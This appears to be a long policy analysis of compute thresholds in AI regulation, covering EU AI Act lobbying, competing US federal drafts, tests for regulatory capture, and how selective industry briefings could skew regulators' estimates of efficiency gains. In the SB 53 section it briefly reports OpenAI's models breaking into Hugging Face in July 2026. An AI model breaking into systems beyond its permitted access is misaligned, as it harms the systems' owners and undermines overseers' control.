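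The timing and the shared argument make it likely that the companies influenced their governments. But both governments had their own reasons to want a national AI industry, so it is hard to say how much the lobbying added. Corporate Europe Observatory also reports a suspicion that Mistral was lobbying for Microsoft, because Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral in February 2024. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to look into it. The investment shows that the two companies had a common interest by then, but not that they had coordinated during the negotiations.

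The Parliament rejected self-regulation. Bertuzzi (2024), who covered the talks for Euractiv, wrote that MEPs found it unacceptable to exempt the most powerful models and leave the burden on smaller companies. Someone has to check a model that thousands of businesses build on, and a start-up that rents access to it is poorly placed to do so.

### From 10^26 to 10^25

On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise with two tiers of duties, and Spain, then chairing the Council, developed it further. France, Germany and Italy still did not support Spain's approach when ambassadors prepared to discuss it on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. Two of the drafts have become public. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) is a note to the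 ambassadors from before that meeting, and *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) dates from after it.

| Provision | Draft of 28 November | Draft of 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that creates a presumption | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP, counted cumulatively |
| Business users that create a presumption | At least 10,000 in the EU | None |
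| Duty to evaluate the model | All general-purpose models | Only models with systemic risk |
| Adversarial testing | Not required | Required for models with systemic risk |
| How the Commission changes the threshold | Implementing act | Delegated act |

The most likely reason for the tenfold cut is that no known model had used 10^26 operations, so the top tier would have been empty. Commission officials said soon afterwards that the aim was to capture the current generation of frontier models, according to *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, a TechCrunch report. They also said the negotiators had not discussed whether specific models such as GPT-4 would be covered. Some critics wanted an even lower threshold. Hacker (2023), a law professor, called 10^25 too high because he thought only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and one or two others exceeded it.

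The lower threshold went against the interests of OpenAI and Google. It did not affect Mistral or Aleph Alpha at the time, since neither had trained a model that large, and the other changes helped them. A start-up with a popular small model no longer risked entering the top tier by signing up 10,000 business customers, and it no longer had to evaluate its models under standard protocols. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, later told Le Monde that the Act was "perfectly manageable for us". The start-ups' campaign seems to have won lighter duties for models below the threshold, but there is little sign that it moved the threshold.

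France kept trying to gather opposition until the ambassadors' vote on 2 February 2024. Germany and Italy dropped their resistance, and France then agreed "with strict conditions". One condition, Bertuzzi reported, was that the EU should reassess the threshold and the criteria for systemic risk.

### How a model enters or leaves the top tier

Under Article 51 of the final Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once it passes 10^25 operations. According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will.

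This first step depends on the company's own calculations. In December 2023, a Commission official said that developers would have to assess whether their models met the threshold. One method is to multiply the number of chips by their rated speed, the running time and the share of the rated speed that the chips reached. That share is hard for an outsider to check. Changing it from 36% to 40% can raise the total for a run from 9 × 10^24 operations to 10^25.

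A company above the threshold can then try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission decides whether the arguments are good enough. Kutterer traces this step to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms. Microsoft and Apple had just contested the Commission's view of four of their services under that law. Under the EU's law on online content, by contrast, a platform that disagrees has to go to court, as Zalando and Amazon did.

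Rebuttal gives lobbyists their most direct opening. The company chooses which tests and technical arguments to submit and knows the model better than officials do, while rivals and the public have no obvious chance to reply. The main protections are the word "exceptionally" and the burden of proof. Kutterer expected developers to use the right to rebut often, because the definitions of high-impact capabilities and systemic risk are circular.

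The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria. The number of business users therefore remained as a factor for officials to consider. Because these criteria leave much to judgement, a company could lobby for a rival's designation as well as against its own. It would probably find delay easier to obtain than a designation, because officials have to do work to designate a model.

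The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act. The Spanish presidency had wanted an implementing act, which would have given national governments more say. Governments can stop a delegated act only if a qualified majority of them objects, so France, Germany and Italy could not block one by themselves. Their companies therefore have more reason to lobby the Commission before it proposes a change.

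The December draft only allowed the Commission to amend the threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads the final Article 51(3) as requiring the Commission to update it when necessary. But the Commission decides when an update is necessary, so a company that prefers the current threshold needs only to persuade officials that the evidence does not yet justify a change.

### The 2025 guidelines

The Act left open how large a model must be to count as general-purpose. A recital in the December 2023 draft had suggested a billion parameters. In April 2025, the Commission opened a consultation on guidelines, proposing a compute threshold of 10^22 operations. Models above it would be presumed general-purpose, but the presumption could be rebutted. In *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*, De Boel, Mithal and colleagues give the example of a model that can only transcribe speech,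 which would not be general-purpose however much compute it used.

The final guidelines of 18 July raised the figure from the proposed 10^22 to 10^23, according to the comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^22 after about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^23 after about 17 trillion. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, used about 8.4 × 10^22 operations, which is above the proposed figure but below the final one. The change mainly spared developers of small models and did not affect the 10^25 threshold.

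One lobbying paper from the consultation, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, is in the German parliament's lobby register. It supports compute as an "imperfect" measure for now, on the grounds that developers have to track it anyway and that the amount of training data is even less reliable. It also proposes a capability-based test as an alternative. Google, by contrast, rejected compute entirely in 2023. An alternative test would need careful drafting, because if developers could choose between the two, each would pick whichever kept its model out of scope.

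Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model may become the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. For Llama 3.1, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Few companies that fine-tune a model use nearly that much, so the rule relieves almost all of them of a provider's obligations. Its weakness is that a company could make a model much more capable through reinforcement learning while using far less than a third of the original compute.

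The guidelines are not binding law, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, bases its enforcement on them. The AI Board, which represents national governments, also gave its input on 30 June, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

### Access to the people who write the rules

Senior Commission officials must publish their meetings with lobbyists, and Corporate Europe Observatory has used such records to count them. In November 2023, it found that 86% of high-level officials' meetings on AI that year had been with industry (*Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, 2023). It later put the figure for 2023 at 78%. It also reported that 66% of MEPs' meetings on the AI Act were with corporate interests. Meta sent governments 134 pages of detailed changes to the Act.

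These figures show that companies had far more access than anyone else, but not what they obtained from it, and officials writing rules for an industry have good reason to talk to it. The counts also cover meetings about AI in general, so we cannot tell how many touched on the threshold. Spending data is also too broad. Each organisation in the EU's Transparency Register gives one yearly estimate for all its lobbying of EU institutions, which does not separate the AI Act from tax, privacy or competition policy.

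After the Act passed, companies turned to the code of practice, which describes how a developer above 10^25 can meet its duties. The code cannot change the threshold, but it largely determines how burdensome it is to cross. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign organisation LobbyControl, quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called an early draft "regulatory overreach". The two groups concluded that big technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting from early on, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. Meta still refused to sign the finished code, so any influence it had did not produce a text it liked.

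The European Commission (2025) says the guidelines came from a public consultation with many kinds of stakeholder and were informed by scientific studies. Its critics describe the process as less open. Anyone can comment in a public consultation, but a company with a legal department can comment at much greater length and can ask for a meeting afterwards.

### The threshold since 2025

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published six outside studies on general-purpose models in October 2025. In one of them, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed reviewing the compute threshold at regular intervals, with regulators and expert groups assessing it continuously. According to the summary in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, they also discussed how to verify the training runs that companies declare and how to find undeclared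 ones. Fixed review dates would make it harder for a company to benefit from delay, because the Commission would have to defend keeping the old threshold.

Another of the studies proposed using a model's reach, or how many people use it, as a sign of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. This measure would resemble the user threshold that negotiators dropped in December 2023. It would catch popular models trained with little compute but, as Google had pointed out, miss a dangerous model with few users. The studies do not bind the Commission.

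By April 2026, the growing number of large models was putting pressure on the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure. The Commission had not committed to doing so. Some of the companies with most to gain from a higher threshold are now European. Mistral was far below 10^25 when it lobbied on the Act, but by mid-2025 Epoch AI listed it among the twelve developers above the threshold.

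The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the digital omnibus, a package meant to simplify its digital laws. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Undergoes Significant Changes* (2026) lists the main changes in the May agreement: a delay to the rules for high-risk uses, an adjusted timetable for marking AI-generated content, bans on some harmful uses and an exemption for certain industrial machinery. The compute threshold is not among them. The agreement also confirmed that the AI Office will supervise AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, according to Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). National authorities keep some areas, such as law enforcement and financial institutions. A company like OpenAI or Google will therefore deal with the same office about its model and much of what it builds on that model, which makes the office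 a more valuable target for lobbying.

The duties for general-purpose models were not delayed, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit that small has to rely heavily on what companies tell it, and each additional model above the threshold gives it more to check.

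In December 2026, the threshold was still 10^25. Raising it would reduce the unit's workload and please near-frontier developers, including European ones. It would also leave out models as capable as those the negotiators set out to cover in 2023, because better methods now produce more capable models with the same compute.

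## Is the proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations an attempt at capture?

Anthropic wants a federal law that starts at 10^25 operations, the same threshold as the European Union's. David Sacks argues that this would help the largest laboratories at the expense of smaller ones. There is little evidence that the threshold is an attempt at capture, mainly because Anthropic's published proposal exempts most of the small companies it would supposedly harm. Other parts of the bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress are harder to defend.

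The accusation of capture predates the bill. In October 2025, Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark by writing that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Clark answered that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", according to The Decoder.

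### The federal drafts

Obernolte and Trahan released their draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It keeps the states' threshold of 10^26 and would impose a three-year suspension of state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Industry had wanted a suspension for some time. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a much broader ten-year moratorium from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum. The new draft's federal transparency and audit duties would also lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

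The suspension would help some small developers directly. California's AB 2013 requires model developers of any size to publish a summary of their training data. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the federal draft would override that law and leave start-ups and open-source developers without an equivalent duty. The same document says the Secretary of Commerce could update "key statutory definitions" by rule. If those include the definition of a frontier model, officials could change the threshold without a vote in Congress, and companies would have good reason to lobby the Commerce Department.

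ArentFox Schiff's lawyers reported that many observers thought the June draft was unlikely to pass, partly because some in industry opposed it. The FRONTIER Act followed in July and, according to Hashim, grew out of that draft.

The developers published their own proposals, including OpenAI's blueprint, which also appeared in June. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the blueprint covered the preemption of state law in far more detail than the definition of thresholds or the methods of measurement. A company that leaves the threshold vague can still argue about it later, once the states have lost their power to act.

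Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which proposed duties for large developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train. These developers would have to publish a risk report every six months, hire independent evaluators, and protect their models from theft. An agency would review the criteria for coverage at least once a year. Anthropic also proposed that Congress override state law only if the federal regime was at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework.

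On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the bill represented the framework's proposals (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. Sacks attacked the bill's threshold the next day, and safety campaigners attacked almost everything else. Anthropic, which had a reputation as the most safety-minded of the leading laboratories, was soon on the defensive (Gold, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, 2026).

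### Which companies each proposal would cover

The Great American AI Act defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue exceeded $500 million. These totals include the revenue of affiliates, whatever they sell.

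Anthropic's framework has a single category, the "covered developer". This is a company that develops models requiring more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue figure would rise with inflation. Each definition covers some companies that the other does not, as five invented companies show.

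| Company | Yearly revenue (from AI) | Yearly AI research spending | Largest model (FLOP) | Great American AI Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young start-up | $40 million (all) | $200 million | 3 × 10^25 | No frontier duties | No duties |
| Growing start-up | $100 million (all) | $400 million | 2 × 10^26 | Lighter duties | No duties |
| Well-funded laboratory | $20 million (all) | $1.5 billion | 2 × 10^26 | No frontier duties | Full duties |
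| Software company | $2 billion ($600 million) | $300 million | 4 × 10^25 | No frontier duties | Full duties |
| Industrial group | $80 billion ($100 million) | $300 million | 2 × 10^26 | Full duties | No duties |

The growing start-up would be better off under Anthropic's framework than under the congressional draft, despite its lower compute threshold. The spending test also closes a gap in the state laws, which impose only light duties on a laboratory that has billions from investors but hardly any sales. The weak point is "AI-derived revenue", because a company that sells AI as part of a larger product has some freedom to decide how much of the price to attribute to the AI.

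Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the October bill "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If the bill keeps both tests, it would exempt most start-ups. If Anthropic or Congress dropped the revenue and spending test, Sacks's objection would become much stronger, because the young start-up in the table would then be subject to all the duties.

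### Sacks's case

In the opening of his October post, reproduced by 24/7 Wall St., Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes reported that after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation, Sacks replied on 30 November that smaller firms and independent developers would bear costs that richer laboratories could absorb more easily. The leading models, at about 10^27 operations, are about a hundred times over the proposed threshold.

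Sacks is right about the gap. Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs would grow 4.6-fold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold gap is about three years of growth. The threshold would therefore cover companies whose training runs are as large as the leaders' were in 2023.

The two tests in California's SB 1047 coincided at a price of $1 for 10^18 operations. At that price, a training run of 10^25 operations costs $10 million, which is 2% of the $500 million revenue threshold. Almost any company that earned enough from AI to meet the revenue test could afford a run that large, and the price of computing keeps falling. In time, the compute threshold would hardly distinguish between such companies, and the law would cover successful AI businesses that train their own models, not only frontier laboratories.

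Companies that adapt other people's models might be covered too. Suppose a software firm earns $600 million from AI and fine-tunes Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. Anthropic's framework does not settle whether the firm has developed a model above 10^25. The EU's guidelines have a one-third rule for such cases, and a federal bill at 10^25 would need a similar rule.

Hashim criticised the October bill because it would override state laws and leave the Commerce Department unable to set standards, so only Congress could make the rules stronger. That rigidity also helps Sacks's argument, because if only Congress could raise the threshold, it might stay at 10^25 long after that figure no longer marked the frontier. The yearly agency review in Anthropic's framework would partly address this problem.

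Anthropic replies that start-ups would be exempt. Amodei said in August that the company tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" while helping smaller competitors (Fortune, 2026). Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup" with $500 million in revenue. WIRED doubted this, since developing a competitive model now costs billions of dollars and a handful of start-ups might well reach that threshold. Both may be right, because a start-up that large is not the kind most people picture when Sacks talks about damage to start-ups.

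The remaining cost is modest as a share of revenue. A company that just passes the $500 million revenue test would pay about 1% of its revenue if compliance cost $5 million a year, as in the earlier invented example. But Anthropic's proposed duties are heavier than the states', and security that can resist foreign spies might cost far more than $5 million a year.

Open-weight developers have a more serious problem than paperwork. Anthropic's framework would let an agency, in extreme cases, require a developer to restrict access to a model already in use. OpenAI or Anthropic can do that by switching off a service, but Meta or Nvidia can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so they might have to be much more cautious before releasing one. Since a revenue test would exempt neither Meta nor Nvidia, a threshold of 10^25 would bring their released models under rules that suit a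 closed developer better. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) notes that Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have disagreed about open models all year.

Venture investors have been making the argument about start-ups for longer. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made a similar case against the compute threshold in SB 1047. Anthropic's framework includes half of what the firm's Appenzeller and Perault later requested, since it adds a revenue test but keeps the compute threshold. They would rather the law regulated the use of AI, so even a better threshold would not satisfy them.

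Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks similarly argued in September that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies. Liability needs no compute threshold and applies to start-ups as well as large companies. But it works poorly for the largest harms, because a company worth $50 million cannot pay for $1 billion of damage and so has too little reason to prevent it.

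### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argues that a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss powerful models. In its framework, it bases the 10^25 threshold on its "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models" and warns that those requirements may fall.

The compute multiplier shows how soon this could matter. If the best methods improve by a factor of m each year, a capability that takes G times the threshold today will drop below the threshold after

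t = ln G / ln m years.

If a capability needs 10^27 operations now and that requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, a company could reach it without crossing 10^26 after about 2.1 years, and without crossing 10^25 after about 4.2. If the requirement falls by a factor of 10 each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the times are one year and two years. Congress has yet to pass any such law, so a threshold of 10^26 could fail to cover new models as capable as today's leading ones soon after the duties began.

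This is a good argument for a lower threshold if today's leading models are dangerous enough to regulate. The federal government has acted as if some are. In June it effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. But the argument is about what companies will be able to do with 10^25 operations in a few years, so it does not show that models of that size are dangerous now. A legislature could instead start at 10^26 and schedule reductions.

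It is also unclear whether Anthropic would gain anything from the lower threshold. In May 2026 Epoch AI's public list had no Anthropic model above 10^26. If the list was right, Anthropic was asking for duties it might otherwise have avoided. More likely, the list was incomplete and Anthropic would be covered at either threshold, in which case it loses little by asking for 10^25. Sam McCandlish, another founder, has given relevant figures for Claude's training runs, but they come from Anthropic.

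### A test for capture

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss were dissatisfied with how freely people use the word "capture". In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they require three things of anyone who alleges it:

1. A defensible account of the public interest, stated clearly enough that evidence could count against it.
2. A shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
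3. Action by the industry that was intended to bring about the shift, and effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

The test is deliberately demanding. Stigler inferred capture largely from who benefited, but a rule can benefit an industry and still be good for the public. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the rule still does some good but less than it should. Capture can create barriers to entry, but it can also weaken rules, which Carpenter calls corrosive capture.

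**Anthropic's threshold.** On a reasonable account of the public interest, the law should cover any model that could contribute materially to a catastrophe, unless covering it would do more harm than good. Sacks would put more weight on competition, but he could accept this wording because lost competition is one of the harms.

The allegation is weak at the second step because Congress has passed nothing, so a policy shift has only been proposed. Lowering the threshold from the states' 10^26 operations to 10^25 would bring more models under supervision. That would go against the public interest if models between the two figures are harmless and the duties hold back useful competitors. Neither Sacks nor Anthropic has publicly settled whether those models are harmless. As for competitors, the revenue and spending test exempts the rivals that fixed costs would hurt most, which removes most of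 the gain from raising rivals' costs.

The third step is partly met, since Anthropic wrote the bill and took it to Congress, clearly intending to change the law. But every company in the dispute lobbies, and Anthropic's lobbying would be capture only if the second step held.

The allegation of capture is stronger against the rest of Anthropic's bill than against the threshold. Under the October draft, evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require licences. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court that owed no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm of a block to the developer, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not require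 it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. States could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk.

In its own June framework, Anthropic suggested licensing and rating evaluators and assigning the best ones to developers at random, to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. The October draft took a weaker approach to certification but still included preemption, which the framework had reserved for a rigorous federal regime. These changes would benefit every frontier developer, including Anthropic, and they fit the pattern of corrosive capture much better than the threshold does.

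There are explanations other than capture. Hashim thought the bill was the work of a company targeted by a "capricious executive branch", and Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. Wanting to limit arbitrary government power is legitimate, and the restriction on Mythos-class models had recently given Anthropic a reason to want this. Cimino said that the company would revise the preemption language and that the standard for blocking a model should not be so high that nobody could meet it. The draft was also stronger than FRONTIER on security, failed containment and automated AI research. At most, then, the draft was an attempt at weak capture that met opposition before any legislator had adopted it.

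A higher threshold that covered only Sacks's "true frontier companies" would presumably be near 10^27. The public-interest argument for it is that it would increase competition, make products cheaper, and let the regulator concentrate on a few companies. Heim and Koessler also accepted some of these reasons.

Raising the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations would relieve companies of duties they have now or will soon have. Whether this would shift the law away from the public interest again depends on how dangerous the models between the two thresholds are. That is unknown, though these models are larger than those between 10^25 and 10^26 and so more likely to be dangerous. Keeping the threshold at 10^26 forever would have a similar effect more slowly, because better methods would let developers build increasingly capable models below it.

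The industry's political action is at least as visible as Anthropic's. Leading the Future, the political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, made the author of New York's RAISE Act its first target. Sacks is a venture capitalist by profession. If commercial interest and political effort were enough to prove capture, they would prove it against both sides. But no American legislature has raised its compute threshold, so the allegation against the industry also lacks a completed policy shift to support it.

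California's SB 53 comes closest to passing the test, because it was narrowed, and the trade associations' letters and the analyses by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection document the change. Besides changing the law's scope and incident reporting, the amendments removed whistleblower protection for contractors and the requirement that developers publish risk assessments of the models they use internally. Developers now give the state confidential summaries instead.

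Raising the revenue floor was a defensible concession, even to someone who worries about catastrophes, because it reduced duties for medium-sized companies. Narrowing the definition of an incident is harder to defend, because it left OpenAI with no duty to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic's June framework has much the same defect, since it counts a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in under the Great American AI Act, which doesn't require actual harm.

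On this one provision, the evidence supports weak capture. The industry asked for a change and got it, and the change left the public less well informed. Lobbying may not have been the cause, because Wiener might have cut the bill to suit Governor Newsom, who had vetoed the previous one, regardless of what the trade associations wrote. It was not strong capture, because SB 53 is still better than no law.

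### Research on capture in AI policy

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about what capture would look like and how companies might achieve it. The experts worried mainly about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. These worries match the corrosive pattern, whereas Sacks worries about incumbents obtaining rules that are too strict for their rivals.

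| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, or deciding which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including direct lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information that officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' deference to people with high status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Anthropic's draft bill is an example of the first channel. Once a company has supplied a complete text, legislators may spend their time amending it instead of considering other approaches. Mowshowitz objected to circulating the draft partly because it could anchor later negotiations.

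Wei and colleagues interviewed only seventeen experts, too few to show how common each channel is. They recorded what the experts believed and did not measure whether any of these channels had changed policy. The interviews also took place before the disputes over SB 53 and the federal drafts. The counts are best read as a list of places to look for influence.

A later CSIS comparison of American state bills and international rules up to June 2026 found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law. Successful corrosive lobbying would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary caution, since legislators tend to start with duties they know companies can carry out. CSIS did not trace who asked for which change, so its comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

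### What a commercial interest can show

A company's interest in a rule helps to predict what it will ask for, but it is usually weak evidence about why. Suppose an observer is unsure whether Anthropic wants the lower threshold for commercial advantage or for safety. The request should change the observer's view only by the ratio of two probabilities:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(request | seeks advantage) / P(request | seeks safety)

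A company that already expects to be covered might ask for a threshold of 10^25 to burden its rivals, and a company that fears dangerous models just below 10^26 might ask for the same threshold. If both are about equally likely to ask, the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the request is almost no evidence of motive. An investor who asks for a higher threshold may likewise be protecting a portfolio or may sincerely value competition.

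A company's requests are more informative when the two motives would lead it to ask for different things. Anthropic's revenue and spending test would exempt small rivals, which a company that wanted to crush them would be unlikely to propose. But the October draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and a company concerned only with safety would be unlikely to allow that. Amodei's proposal for a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves, which Parekh describes, would slow Anthropic's own research. However, a limit that bound every company could also preserve the leaders' advantage, so the proposal is less of a sacrifice than it seems.

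Even if regulators knew the motive behind the proposal, they would still have to work out the right threshold, because a company's proposed rule can be good or bad whatever its motive. To do that, they need to know what models trained with 10^25 to 10^26 operations can do and how quickly that is changing, and most of the people with that knowledge work for the companies that the rule would cover.

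## How can industry briefings distort a regulator's estimate of the multiplier?

A company can push a regulator's estimate of the multiplier up or down several-fold, without saying anything false, by choosing which experiments to report, what to compare them with, and which computation to count. There is good evidence that these choices change the estimate, but much less evidence that companies have used them to mislead anyone. None of the studies and statements discussed below describes a regulator adopting a wrong multiplier because of a briefing, but most briefings are private, so a distorted one might leave no public trace.

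Whether a company would push the estimate up or down depends on its position. A near-frontier developer that wants the threshold left unchanged would want the regulator to estimate a low multiplier. A developer that expects to be covered anyway, and wants its rivals covered too, would want a high one. A company that opposes compute thresholds altogether might also want a high estimate, because it could then argue that methods improve too quickly for any fixed number to work. Google came close to this in its 2023 lobbying paper when it argued that better algorithms and distillation were making small models surprisingly capable.

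### What a regulator needs to know

To keep a threshold tied to a capability, a regulator has to know how much compute current models used, what each developer included in its total, and how quickly the compute needed for that capability is falling. Developers have the best information on all three.

| Fact | Who holds it | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training total of each model | The developer; a cloud provider knows how long its chips ran | Estimate it from chips, model size or test scores |
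| Savings from better methods | The developer, from experiments at full scale | Run small experiments, or compare published models |
| Compute used for reinforcement learning, synthetic data and teacher models | The developer | Mostly guess |
| What a model can do | The developer first, then anyone with access | Test the model after release |

Developers have a commercial reason to keep these figures private. Anyone can roughly measure how capable a released model is. If the developer also publishes the total training compute, a competitor can compare the two to work out how good the developer's methods are. The competitor can also use the total to roughly estimate the training cost and, from that, the developer's profit margins.

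OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged the problem in November 2026 when he published a related measure of the company's progress. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes him as writing that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), agreed that laboratories rarely share such data and responded by publishing Anthropic's own curve. Secrecy is therefore poor evidence that a company is hiding something from regulators in particular.

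### Misleading with true statements

A developer can distort the estimate by choosing which experiments to present. Suppose it runs ten experiments to measure how much its methods improved in a year. The true multiplier is 4, and the results scatter around it with a standard deviation of a factor of 1.5. The highest genuine result will typically be about 7.5 and the lowest about 2.1. If a regulator divides a threshold of 10^26 by the multiplier each year, the threshold after two years will be 1.8 × 10^24 using the highest result and 2.2 × 10^25 using the lowest, a twelvefold difference.

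A company can also choose which innovations to test. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, an online critique of the low published estimates, objects that one set of experiments by Gundlach and co-authors tested only six of the more than forty innovations the field had produced. By the critic's count, a newer training technique called Muon alone halves the compute needed. The objection is fair, but a briefing that multiplied forty separate savings together would overstate the total, because the savings overlap. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues described earlier, the combined gain was about a third of the product of the separate gains.

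A company can make the multiplier look smaller by choosing which efficiency gains to count. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a breakdown in which methods became 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help larger models more account for a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 for changes that help models of every size. The total gain is 2.2 times a year, but the part that does not depend on scale is only 1.09 times a year. A company that briefed a regulator on "improvements available to all developers" could give the second figure, which would suggest that the threshold hardly needs to fall.

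The estimate also depends on the starting date. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Developers of large models made that switch years ago, so a series that starts in 2020 leaves out most of the progress in one that starts in 2012.

Even when a company publishes a whole series of results, as OpenAI did, the estimated rate of improvement can depend heavily on the dates chosen. Pachocki released the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pre-training, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

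In *gw's Shortform*, the commentator gw (2026) thought the jump had a more mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, the slow and fast periods should be averaged together, which gives a little under 0.05 a year. A regulator told only about 2026 would get a figure more than three times higher. The series also mixes the effects of better methods with those of more compute, so it can't give a multiplier by itself.

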